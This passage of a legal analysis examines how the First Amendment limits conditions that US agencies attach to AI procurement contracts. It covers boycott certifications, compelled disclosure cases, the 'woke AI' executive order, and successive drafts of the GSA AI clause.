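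The *Arkansas Times*, a newspaper, refused to sign the certification and lost business from a state college, according to MTSU's *Arkansas Times v. Waldrip (8th Circuit)*. It sued, arguing that the certification was an unconstitutional condition and compelled speech. A trial judge dismissed the case, but a three-judge appeals panel revived it in 2021. The full Eighth Circuit then ruled against the newspaper in *Arkansas Times LP v. Mark Waldrip* (2022), with one of ten judges dissenting.

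The newspaper relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white-owned businesses. Judge Jonathan Kobes read that case as protecting the speeches, marches and pickets that accompanied the boycott, but not the refusal to buy. He reasoned that an observer can't learn a company's views from its choice of suppliers unless the company explains it, and compared this to a law school's treatment of recruiters. He also read the Arkansas law narrowly. It covered refusals to deal, ending business activities and "other actions" meant to limit commerce with Israel, and he read "other actions" to mean only commercial ones. Under that reading, the newspaper could still criticise Israel and the law.

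Kobes then rejected the claim of compelled speech. Signing a term it disliked did not require the company to endorse or spread a message in public. He treated the signature as a factual disclosure that helped the state check compliance with a rule about conduct.

Judge Jane Kelly, dissenting, thought the law also restricted speech. It let officials treat a company's own statements as evidence of a boycott, and one of its stated aims was to avoid companies that "support or promote" boycotts. The form Arkansas gave the newspaper did not define "boycott", so a cautious contractor might stop saying things the law allowed. Applying the 2013 test, she thought the promise restricted what contractors said outside their contracts, because Arkansas had not explained how the promise defined the limits of the state's spending.

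Federal trial courts had already ruled against similar laws in Kansas (*Koontz v. Watson*) and Arizona (*Jordahl v. Brnovich*). Kelly cited both decisions as recognising that taking part in a boycott can be protected activity. The Ninth Circuit vacated the Arizona decision in 2020 because the dispute had become moot. The Supreme Court declined to hear the newspaper's appeal in 2023 (Bernstein, 2024, *Arkansas Times LP v. Waldrip and the Right to Boycott*). *Preserving the Right to Boycott* (Harrelson, 2023) argues that the Eighth Circuit undercut an important form of political expression.

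*FAIR* supports the Arkansas law less than Kobes suggested. The Solomon Amendment depended only on how much access recruiters got, regardless of a school's reasons. The Arkansas law depends partly on purpose, so a company can drop an Israeli supplier over price but may break the law if it does so in protest. Arkansas could answer that laws against hiring discrimination also depend on motive and still regulate conduct. But a rule that singles out protest comes closer to regulating opinion than a rule about recruiters' access does.

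### Testing and securing every model

The whole-company clause mostly requires testing and securing models, which is conduct. An observer who learned that a company had skipped a test could not tell whether it was protesting, saving money or running late. Under *FAIR*, the company could not turn the omission into speech by explaining it. The clause also applies regardless of the company's reasons, which makes it easier to defend than the Arkansas certification.

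The clause's reach beyond the contract does not make this part of it unconstitutional. The 2013 test protects speech outside a program, and *FAIR* upheld a condition under which a whole university could lose funding because of how one of its schools treated recruiters. If Congress could directly require every AI company to run a set of tests, it could require the same of its contractors. A vendor would do better to argue that the agency lacks statutory authority to regulate its consumer products or, against a state, that federal law preempts the term.

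The agency could also ask the vendor to certify that it had run the tests. Under the Eighth Circuit's reasoning, the certification would only help verify compliance with a rule about conduct. The same reasoning would apply to a public computing program that required a university laboratory to test the models that the laboratory builds on its own machines.

The words "to the standards in Attachments A and B" create the clause's free speech problem. Suppose Attachment A requires the farm-loan chatbot to decline questions about elections, which is sensible for a chatbot that speaks for the agency. The whole-company clause would require the vendor's consumer model to decline private customers' questions about elections too. If a model's outputs are protected speech, which courts have not settled, a law imposing that rule directly would have to meet strict scrutiny and would very likely fail.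 The agency could not defend the rule as a limit on its own program, because it pays only for the farm-loan chatbot.

Other tests in Attachment A would fare better. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network on its own measures what the software does, so a pass mark would be easier to defend as a rule about function. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent does depend on content, but the danger is grave and the rule could be narrow. Congress might be able to impose that rule on every developer, and if so, an agency could also make it a condition.

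If Attachment B requires secrecy, it raises a similar problem, because the vendor could no longer publish the weights of any model. If a court treated publishing weights as speech, the agency would find secrecy harder to justify for models it does not use than for the one it is buying.

An agency that wants a whole-company clause should therefore require the vendor to run the tests on all its models, but set pass marks for content only for the model it is buying. It should also check compliance from test records, since Kelly's objection to using a company's statements as evidence applies here too.

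### From following a procedure to holding a belief

The pledge clause requires a vendor to adopt the position that "Advanced AI threatens human survival, and its development should slow down", and to post it on its website. The clause closely resembles the policy that the Supreme Court rejected in 2013. Congress could not order companies to hold this opinion, and a company that professes it to satisfy the agency cannot disown it elsewhere without looking dishonest. Speaking through an affiliate would not solve the problem, for the reasons Roberts gave. A pledge that advanced AI is harmless and its development should speed up would fail for the same reasons.

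The government's greater freedom as a buyer comes from its need for goods and services that work, and a vendor's opinion about human survival doesn't affect how well a chatbot explains loan rules. An agency would therefore gain little by replying that the 2013 case concerned grants. The Eighth Circuit accepted that government may not make a benefit depend on endorsing a message, even though it upheld the Arkansas certification. Scalia's relevance test would not help the agency much either, since the pledge has as little to do with farm loans as prostitution has to do with defence contracts.

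The pledge's relevance would matter more if the agency were paying groups to campaign for an international treaty to slow AI development. Scalia would probably have allowed the agency to demand the pledge in that case. Under the majority's rule, the agency could choose groups that already supported a treaty and pay them to argue for one, but it could not require them to adopt that view as their own.

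Many real clauses would fall between a promise to run a test and a statement of belief. The table moves from the first to the second in small steps.

| Wording the vendor must accept | What it commits the vendor to | Likely result under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| "We will run the agency's tests on the loan chatbot before each update." | Conduct under the contract | Valid |
| "We will run the agency's tests on every model we make." | Conduct outside the contract | Probably valid |
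| "We certify to the agency that we ran these tests." | A fact about its compliance | Probably valid |
| "We understand that the agency considers advanced AI dangerous." | Knowing the agency's view | Probably valid in the contract, doubtful on the vendor's website |
| "We share the agency's view that AI development needs more caution." | An opinion | Probably invalid |
| "We believe that advanced AI threatens human survival." | An opinion | Invalid |

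The wording fails if a vendor that disagrees with the agency cannot honestly accept it. A vendor that thinks the tests are a waste of time can still promise to run them, certify that it ran them and acknowledge the agency's view, but it cannot truthfully say that it shares that view. The milder wording about caution still makes vendors take a side, though many would sign it without complaint. The groups that sued in 2005 objected to having to take a side, even though they did not support prostitution either.

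Requiring the acknowledgement becomes constitutionally doubtful when it must appear on the vendor's own website, because the government cannot always make people carry its message, even if readers know the message is the government's. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their licence plates. An agency that wants to warn the public about AI can put the warning on its own chatbot, as its own speech.

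Agencies could also run into this problem by accident if they required a vendor to "adopt a safety policy". If the policy is a set of instructions to staff, such as who must approve a release and which tests must come first, the vendor is promising to follow a procedure. But in their safety policies, developers often also explain which dangers they take seriously. A clause requiring the policy to describe loss of human control over AI as a catastrophic risk would dictate an opinion, even if the rest of the policy were procedural. The agency could avoid this by requiring tests for loss of control and leaving the vendor free to say how likely it thinks the danger is.

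## 2015 to 2026: Conditions that require disclosure or shape expression

Requiring a vendor to publish a safety policy compels it to speak, though not to agree with the agency. Under *FAIR*, an agency with enough statutory authority could impose this requirement on its vendors if Congress could impose it on every AI developer. Most of the relevant cases therefore concern industry-wide laws rather than government contracts.

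### Facts a business must disclose

The most lenient test for disclosure laws comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer, advertised in Ohio newspapers to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and told them that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission.

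Under the *Zauderer* test, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The test applies only to commercial speech, which includes advertising and some other speech closely connected with a sale. Sokhansanj and Arnold's *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) notes that most disclosure laws survive it. Judges may apply intermediate scrutiny to requirements for commercial disclosures that do not qualify for *Zauderer*, and they usually apply strict scrutiny when the disclosure is not commercial speech.

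A required statement can be controversial even if it seems factual. The Securities and Exchange Commission required companies that used certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours to investigate whether the trade had financed armed groups. Some then had to report that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The D.C. Circuit struck down that reporting requirement in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* in 2014 and, after a rehearing, again in 2015. The majority limited *Zauderer* to advertisements and product labels. It also found the statement controversial because it implied that a company shared the moral blame for a war, and said the government was only speculating that the reports would reduce the fighting.

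The Supreme Court narrowed *Zauderer* in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required certain licensed clinics for pregnant women, including clinics that opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held, by five votes to four, that *Zauderer*'s lenient test did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Justice Clarence Thomas added that he was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

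Some courts now treat scientific disagreement as a controversy too. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit upheld a notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. But Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risks. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a mandatory warning that it could would be hard to defend. A requirement to report how often a chatbot gave wrong answers would be much easier to defend.

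### Contractors and alleged labour violations

The closest precedent for a disclosure condition in federal purchasing comes from a Texas trial court. In 2014, President Obama ordered agencies to ask companies bidding for contracts worth more than $500,000 about their record under fourteen federal labour laws and orders, covering matters such as wages, workplace safety and discrimination. Under the rule that followed, bidders had to report violations from the previous three years and update the list every six months during the contract. The reports would go on a public website, and contracting officers would use them to judge whether a bidder had enough integrity to get the work.

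The word "violation" covered much more than court judgments. A company had to report a complaint or citation from an agency's staff even if it was contesting the charge and nobody had held a hearing, and whether or not the alleged violation had happened on government work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, issued more than 3,000 findings of reasonable cause a year but took only about 150 such cases to court.

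Associations of contractors sued in *Associated Builders and Contractors v. Rung*. Judge Marcia Crone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas blocked the reporting requirements on October 24, 2016, the day before they were due to take effect. In her *Memorandum and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2016), she concluded that they probably compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment.

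The government argued that it was asking only for uncontroversial facts. Crone replied that a complaint records the opinion of the official who brought it, which may turn out to be wrong. Relying on the conflict-minerals ruling, she wrote that contractors would have to "publicly condemn" themselves, and that letting them post an explanation did not fix this. She also found no evidence that unproven accusations on private projects predicted poor work on government ones. Most of the studies the government cited covered the most severe violations in closed cases.

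Crone gave little weight to the government's role as a buyer. Citing *O'Hare*, *Perry* and the Fifth Circuit's *Renda* decision, she wrote that the government could not compel speech "as the price of maintaining eligibility" for contracts. Her statement is too broad, because those cases concerned punishment for past speech, not what a buyer may ask about its purchase. She also did not discuss the Supreme Court's 2013 distinction between conditions inside and outside a program, though she would probably have reached the same result under it because the rule covered so much private work.

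Besides relying on the First Amendment, Crone found that the Procurement Act did not authorise the rule, that the rule conflicted with the labour laws' own enforcement procedures, and that it denied contractors a fair hearing. Officials had estimated that the rule would cost about $474 million in its first year and could not quantify any benefit. She still let the government require contractors to give workers a statement of their hours and pay.

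*Rung* was one trial judge's prediction of who would win, and it does not bind other judges. In *Federal Court Temporarily Enjoins Parts of the Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces*, Akin Gump expected the government to appeal to the Fifth Circuit, but Congress repealed the rule in March 2017, before that court had ruled on Judge Crone's reasoning.

The Fifth Circuit later decided a similar case, and its ruling does bind trial judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A 2023 Texas law required companies that sold library books to public schools to rate the books' sexual content. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the court held that the law probably compelled speech. It found that *Zauderer* did not apply, because vendors had to weigh many factors and apply community standards to rate a book, which required judgement as well as facts. An agency would face the same objection if it required vendors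 to rate their models' danger on the agency's own scale and then published the ratings.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California has passed several disclosure laws that companies have challenged in the Ninth Circuit. One required social media companies to report how they handled state-chosen categories of content, such as hate speech and misinformation. A trial judge upheld it under *Zauderer*, but in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. It found that the reports were not commercial speech because companies had to address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The panel suggested, however, that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

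In 2026, the Ninth Circuit heard what Swift (2026) described as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its general sources, approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets comparable to the formula for Coca-Cola. Supporters of the law compare the summary to a list of ingredients.

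Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law on March 4, 2026. According to his opinion, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's. He seemed inclined to find them factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* mainly for misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to say whether California had asked for more than it needed, and warned that xAI might still win. The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

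On November 18, 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law remains in force during the appeal. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws.

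Nine days before xAI's request, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which is probably the best current guide to mandatory risk assessments. The case concerns two California climate laws, one for companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue and one for those with more than $500 million. The panel distinguished three kinds of disclosure:

- Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The majority treated these reports as commercial speech, because they contain facts that matter to investors, and upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny.
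- Companies would also have had to report emissions by others, such as their suppliers. The majority held that this was not commercial speech. A company would have to collect the data from other businesses or estimate it, and the link to investors' decisions was too weak to survive strict scrutiny.
- Companies would have had to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. This requirement also failed strict scrutiny.

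Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the majority objected to the risk reports. A company would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and harm to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its plans. The majority considered these value-laden judgements on a contested political subject. It thought California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. By contrast, a company reporting its own emissions did not have to "assign moral significance" to them, according to a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

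*Sanchez* is a preliminary ruling, and one of the three judges dissented in part. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that the trial court still has to decide the merits and that either side may ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

Two state laws already impose duties similar to those in the publication clause. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents. According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, most of its requirements took effect in January 2026, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements.

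No court appears to have ruled on whether either law's disclosure duties violate the First Amendment. In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold discussed both laws and the litigation over AI transparency without naming any suit against either law. One possible reason is that some developers, including Anthropic, support the laws. After *Sanchez*, a developer would have a stronger case against a requirement to publish risk assessments than against a requirement to describe its safety procedures.

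### Building a model to the government's order

Disclosure terms require a company to describe its model, but a contract can also specify how the company must build it. Doğa Özden, then a law student at Cornell, argued in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* that such requirements can be compelled speech too. Özden relied on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Both sides in that case had agreed that her custom websites would be expressive.

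Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long statement of values that it calls a constitution. Özden argues that the company expresses itself when it writes this document and when its researchers make judgement calls during training, such as whether a model refuses too many requests. On his view, the finished model is an expressive work like the website, and forcing Anthropic to retrain it with values the company rejects would be like forcing the designer to celebrate a marriage she opposed. His argument does not depend on whether Claude's answers are themselves speech.

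Özden's argument would not protect developers from every safety rule. In his example, a law against training civilian robots to kill would have to survive strict scrutiny, because it would regulate the values a company teaches its model. A law that forbids civilian robots to kill could avoid strict scrutiny, because the company could comply by adding a filter or a mechanical lock. He accepts that strict scrutiny is a harsh test for the training law, but he thinks it would be worse to let Congress require every model to support the president's policies.

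He also considers SB 53 and the RAISE Act content-neutral, which would mean they need only a rational basis. That seems too optimistic, because both laws require companies to write about specified topics, and the Ninth Circuit applied at least intermediate scrutiny to every disclosure requirement in *Sanchez*.

Writing on Dorf on Law, Michael Dorf was more cautious about the *303 Creative* argument. He saw a difference between Claude and an animal trap, because language models are in a sense built out of expression. But he took no position on whether the claim would succeed, since he did not know enough about how Anthropic makes custom models.

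An agency could reply that a made-to-order model is a product and that customers may specify what they buy. Calling it a product is not enough by itself, because Colorado said the same about the websites in *303 Creative v. Elenis* and lost. The agency's stronger argument is that Colorado's law applied to the designer's whole business, while the agency is ordering one chatbot for its own use. If the agency wants a loan chatbot that avoids discussing elections, a vendor that objects can decline the job, as a speechwriter can decline to write for a politician. The condition stays inside the program because it covers the speech the agency is paying for.

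That reply would not justify demanding that the vendor retrain the models it sells to everyone else, or punishing the vendor's other business because it declined the order. The test clause avoids most of the difficulty by specifying the results the purchased model must produce, which a vendor may be able to achieve with a filter, without changing the model's values.

### Giving test results to the buyer

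The report clause requires a vendor to disclose its safety test results for the model it is selling. This fits Bernal's reasoning about commercial speech well, because a careful customer would want those results when deciding whether to use the product. The agency also has a good argument that the report is part of the funded program, since it cannot easily judge whether the loan chatbot works without seeing the test results.

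Confidentiality helps the agency, but the First Amendment can still apply. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and give the assessments to the state on request. California pointed out that the assessments would stay confidential, but the court replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives compelled speech. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement because businesses had to "opine" on the risk that children would see harmful content. Unlike the report clause, which covers one purchase, the California law covered private services across an industry.

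Confidentiality mainly helps by removing the public self-condemnation that troubled Crone. It also reduces the risk to trade secrets. But the agency's promise is subject to public records laws. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy, which the clause provides. A state or city should check its own records law before making the same promise.

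Test results are mostly facts, such as that a vendor's chatbot invented an eligibility rule in 12 of 1,000 conversations. If the vendor thinks the test is poorly designed, the clause leaves it free to say so. Requiring the vendor to predict how likely the chatbot is to seriously mislead a farmer would be somewhat riskier legally, because a prediction is less factual than a test result. The requirement would probably still be valid, because the vendor would be giving its customer its own assessment of the product and would not have to adopt the agency's view.

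*Rung* is therefore a weak precedent against the report clause. The labour rule required public reports of unproven accusations, many of them unrelated to government work, whereas the report clause requires private reports of the vendor's test results for the product the government is buying. If an agency extended the clause to tests on all the vendor's models, much of this difference would disappear, even if the results stayed confidential.

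### Publishing risk assessments for every frontier model

The publication clause is harder to defend because it covers all of a vendor's frontier models, including ones the agency will never use. Under the 2013 test, the agency cannot describe the clause as a limit on its own program. It would have to argue that government could require the same publication directly, and *NIFLA*, the conflict-minerals ruling and *Sanchez* would be relevant to that argument. *Rung* also helps the vendor, since Crone objected to public reports about a contractor's private work.

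Courts would probably treat the two documents that the clause requires differently. A safety policy that describes which tests the vendor runs and who can stop a release states facts about the vendor's own operations, much like a report of its emissions. The *X Corp.* panel's remark about existing moderation policies also supports requiring the vendor to publish it. The agency would have a weaker case if it specified which dangers the policy must discuss, or if a vendor had no policy and had to write one.

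A risk assessment mixes facts with predictions and value judgements. The developer can report as fact how often its model helped testers plan a cyberattack. It also has to predict whether criminals will use the model that way, which depends on other people, and judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable. The agency could argue that AI risk assessments differ from the climate reports in *Sanchez* because they concern what a company's own product can do, while the climate reports concerned outside events. That is a good argument for requiring companies to publish test results, but a much weaker one for requiring them to publish an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

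The agency may not be able to defend a requirement to publish assessments by arguing that a contract is the kind of incentive for voluntary disclosure that the Ninth Circuit suggested. The government could have made the same argument about the AIDS money in 2013, and the policy requirement still failed. Giving bidders extra credit for publishing assessments, without requiring them to, would be somewhat easier to defend, though courts have not settled whether that would be valid.

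Unreleased models raise another problem. Bernal reasoned that training-data summaries help people choose among the models on the market, but people cannot choose a model that is not for sale. The agency could argue that investors care about unreleased models, as they do about emissions. That argument would help the agency treat factual reports as commercial speech, but *Sanchez* suggests that it would not be enough for speculative reports.

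In the Ninth Circuit, the risk-assessment part of the clause would therefore probably fail as written. In the D.C. Circuit, the conflict-minerals ruling would keep the agency from using *Zauderer* for reports that are neither advertisements nor product labels. The result is less certain in other circuits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief in which the institute asked the Ninth Circuit to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

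An agency could reduce the First Amendment risk by requiring a vendor to publish only its existing safety policy and the factual results of tests on models it sells, with exceptions for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. If the agency wants the public to read a judgement about how dangerous a model is, it can evaluate the model itself and publish its findings.

A California agency could require its vendors to comply with SB 53. If the law's disclosure duties are constitutional, the condition is constitutional too under *FAIR*. If a court strikes down the duty to publish risk assessments, the agency probably could not impose the same duty by contract.

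## 2023 to 2026: Safety and neutrality terms in government AI purchasing

The federal government's own AI purchasing terms require less of vendors than the publication clause does. They mostly require vendors to provide documents about the product and to protect the government's data. The most disputed terms concern how a model handles politics.

### From managing risk to "woke AI"

In October 2023, President Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to write rules for the agencies' own use of AI. OMB's March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, covered AI that could affect people's rights or safety, such as software that helps decide who gets a benefit. An agency had to assess the likely effects of such a system and test it in realistic conditions before using it, and then keep monitoring it. That autumn, OMB extended these concerns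 to purchasing in M-24-18, telling agencies to write contracts that would get them the documents and test results they needed from vendors.

Memoranda like these bind agencies, and they affect a vendor only through its contract. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls them "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into working procedures.

The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025. In the White House announcement (2025), a federal technology official blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes for the government's slow adoption of AI. The change was smaller than that language suggests, because *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects. A companion memorandum on purchasing,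 M-25-22, directed agencies to favour American AI, avoid depending on one vendor, and stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without consent.

None of these four memoranda set rules for vendors on a model's political output. The resulting terms resemble the testing, security and reporting clauses and raise few free speech problems.

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, did address politics. President Trump signed it on July 23, 2025. It lets agencies buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

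- Truth-seeking: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: the model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

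The order's main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

OMB put the principles into practice that December, mostly through requests for documentation. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model: its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guides for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, the kinds of output its filters block, and the results of the vendor's bias tests. It may also ask about changes made to comply with any non-federal government's rules, which would seem to include California's. Where practicable, it should not require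 vendors to disclose model weights.

The December memorandum covers every language model an agency buys, whatever the intended use. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

These requests look much like the report clause. They concern the product on sale, and many vendors already have the documents. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The complaint is fair as a matter of accountability, but self-evaluation also makes the requests easier to defend under the First Amendment, because a vendor can report how it tested for bias without accepting the government's definition of bias.

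The memorandum's penalties are more worrying for vendors. Under it, agencies should label the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label could also matter under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly bills the government while breaking a requirement material to payment can have to pay triple damages, plus a penalty for each invoice. The law firm Baker Botts thought OMB had chosen its wording to support such claims, but noted that the Supreme Court does not treat a label alone as enough to make a requirement material.

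A vendor that might owe triple damages under a vague standard has good reason to remove anything an official could call ideological. Brennan similarly worried in *Speiser* that taxpayers who had to prove their innocence would avoid lawful speech too.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that federal agencies use to buy commercial products. On March 6, 2026, it proposed adding its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, to those contracts. It published a revised draft in June and issued a final version at the end of September.

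Two terms in the March draft would have limited a vendor's ability to enforce its own safety rules. One gave the government a licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the other, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that the second term did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. Baker Botts concluded that this term targeted the instructions, filters and use restrictions that a vendor puts around a model. The firm also saw it as a general version of the Pentagon's demand that a vendor accept "any lawful use".

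The ban on refusals was hard to reconcile with the truth-seeking principle. As Baker Botts pointed out, vendors often make a model decline questions that it can't answer reliably. A vendor might find that its farm-loan chatbot is usually wrong when it predicts whether an application will succeed, and so make it decline to predict. Under the March draft, that refusal could have violated the ban, but letting the chatbot make unreliable predictions could have violated the truth-seeking principle.

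The ban would also have moved safety decisions from the vendor to the agency. An agency could still have asked for a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb, but the vendor could not have insisted on that refusal. That might be bad policy, but a First Amendment challenge would have been difficult because the ban applied to the system the government was using and left the vendor's private business alone. An unwilling vendor could also have declined to sell. A vendor could have compared itself to the designer in *303 Creative*, but it would first have had to show that the chatbot's answers were the vendor's own expression.

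GSA dropped both terms in June. The new licence covered only the purposes of the contract and the features that the vendor sells commercially, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). But the neutrality terms became stricter. The March draft required a contractor to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that its system followed the Unbiased AI Principles, while the June draft required the contractor to ensure it. The June draft no longer named DEI as a dogma, but it listed ways ideology might get into a model, such as the choice of training data.

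Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final version mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Will does not say that the "any lawful" licence or the ban on refusals returned.

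| Subject | March draft | June draft | Version effective October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful purpose | Purposes of the contract | No reported return to the March wording |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Banned | Ban removed | No reported ban |
| Conflicts with the vendor's own terms | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails |
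| Notice within 72 hours | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Security incidents | Material violations of the clause |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for any company that provides the AI, even indirectly | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Must ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
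| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

The precedence rule appears in all three versions of the clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the final clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, including terms that users accept with a click. But without the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals, the rule is much less of a threat to a vendor's safety policies. For example, a vendor's policy against helping to design weapons would no longer obviously conflict with the clause.

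The duty to give notice within 72 hours also changed. The first two drafts required contractors to report security incidents to the contracting officer and the federal cybersecurity agency, and to give daily updates until the problem was solved. The final clause requires a contractor to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause, and to report within seven days any material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less truthful or less well guarded. Both duties require the contractor to speak, but only to its customer and about its work under the contract, so they are easier to defend than most disclosure laws that courts have struck down.

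GSA issued the final version of the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from October 19. It covers chatbots, agents and document tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule contracts on November 6.

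### Protecting the government's data

The drafts gave the government ownership of what its staff typed into a model and what the model produced. Vendors could not use this material to train models or guide their marketing. They had to keep it apart from other customers' data, limit and log access by their own staff, and delete it when the contract ended. These terms are the security clause in practice, though they protect the agency's data more than the model's weights.

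The final version adds a category called "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or what it may be planning. If the farm-loan agency's staff suddenly ask a chatbot hundreds of questions about drought relief, a list of those questions could reveal a program before the agency announces it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test at a GSA hearing in July.

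These rules can restrict a vendor's speech as well as its handling of data, because a vendor that published a study of officials' questions would reveal protected records. An agency could defend that restriction as part of the job, like the secrecy duties of intelligence staff.

### Objections from industry and civil-liberties groups

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Many companies objected to being held responsible for models they did not control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, whose software platforms include other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does. A contractors' coalition similarly said that companies that only operate a model cannot guarantee its political neutrality.

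Nvidia pointed out that the draft put duties on developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, even though these developers might never see government data or know that an agency was using their model. Since the developers could not meet those duties, contractors could not offer their models. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but also called the duties unworkable for these developers.

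GSA accepted much of this criticism. The final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, and requires the main contractor to use "best efforts" in vetting them. The main contractor also does not have to pass the rules about foreign control on to developers of fully open models, which have public code, training data and weights. This exception does not cover models for which only the weights are public.

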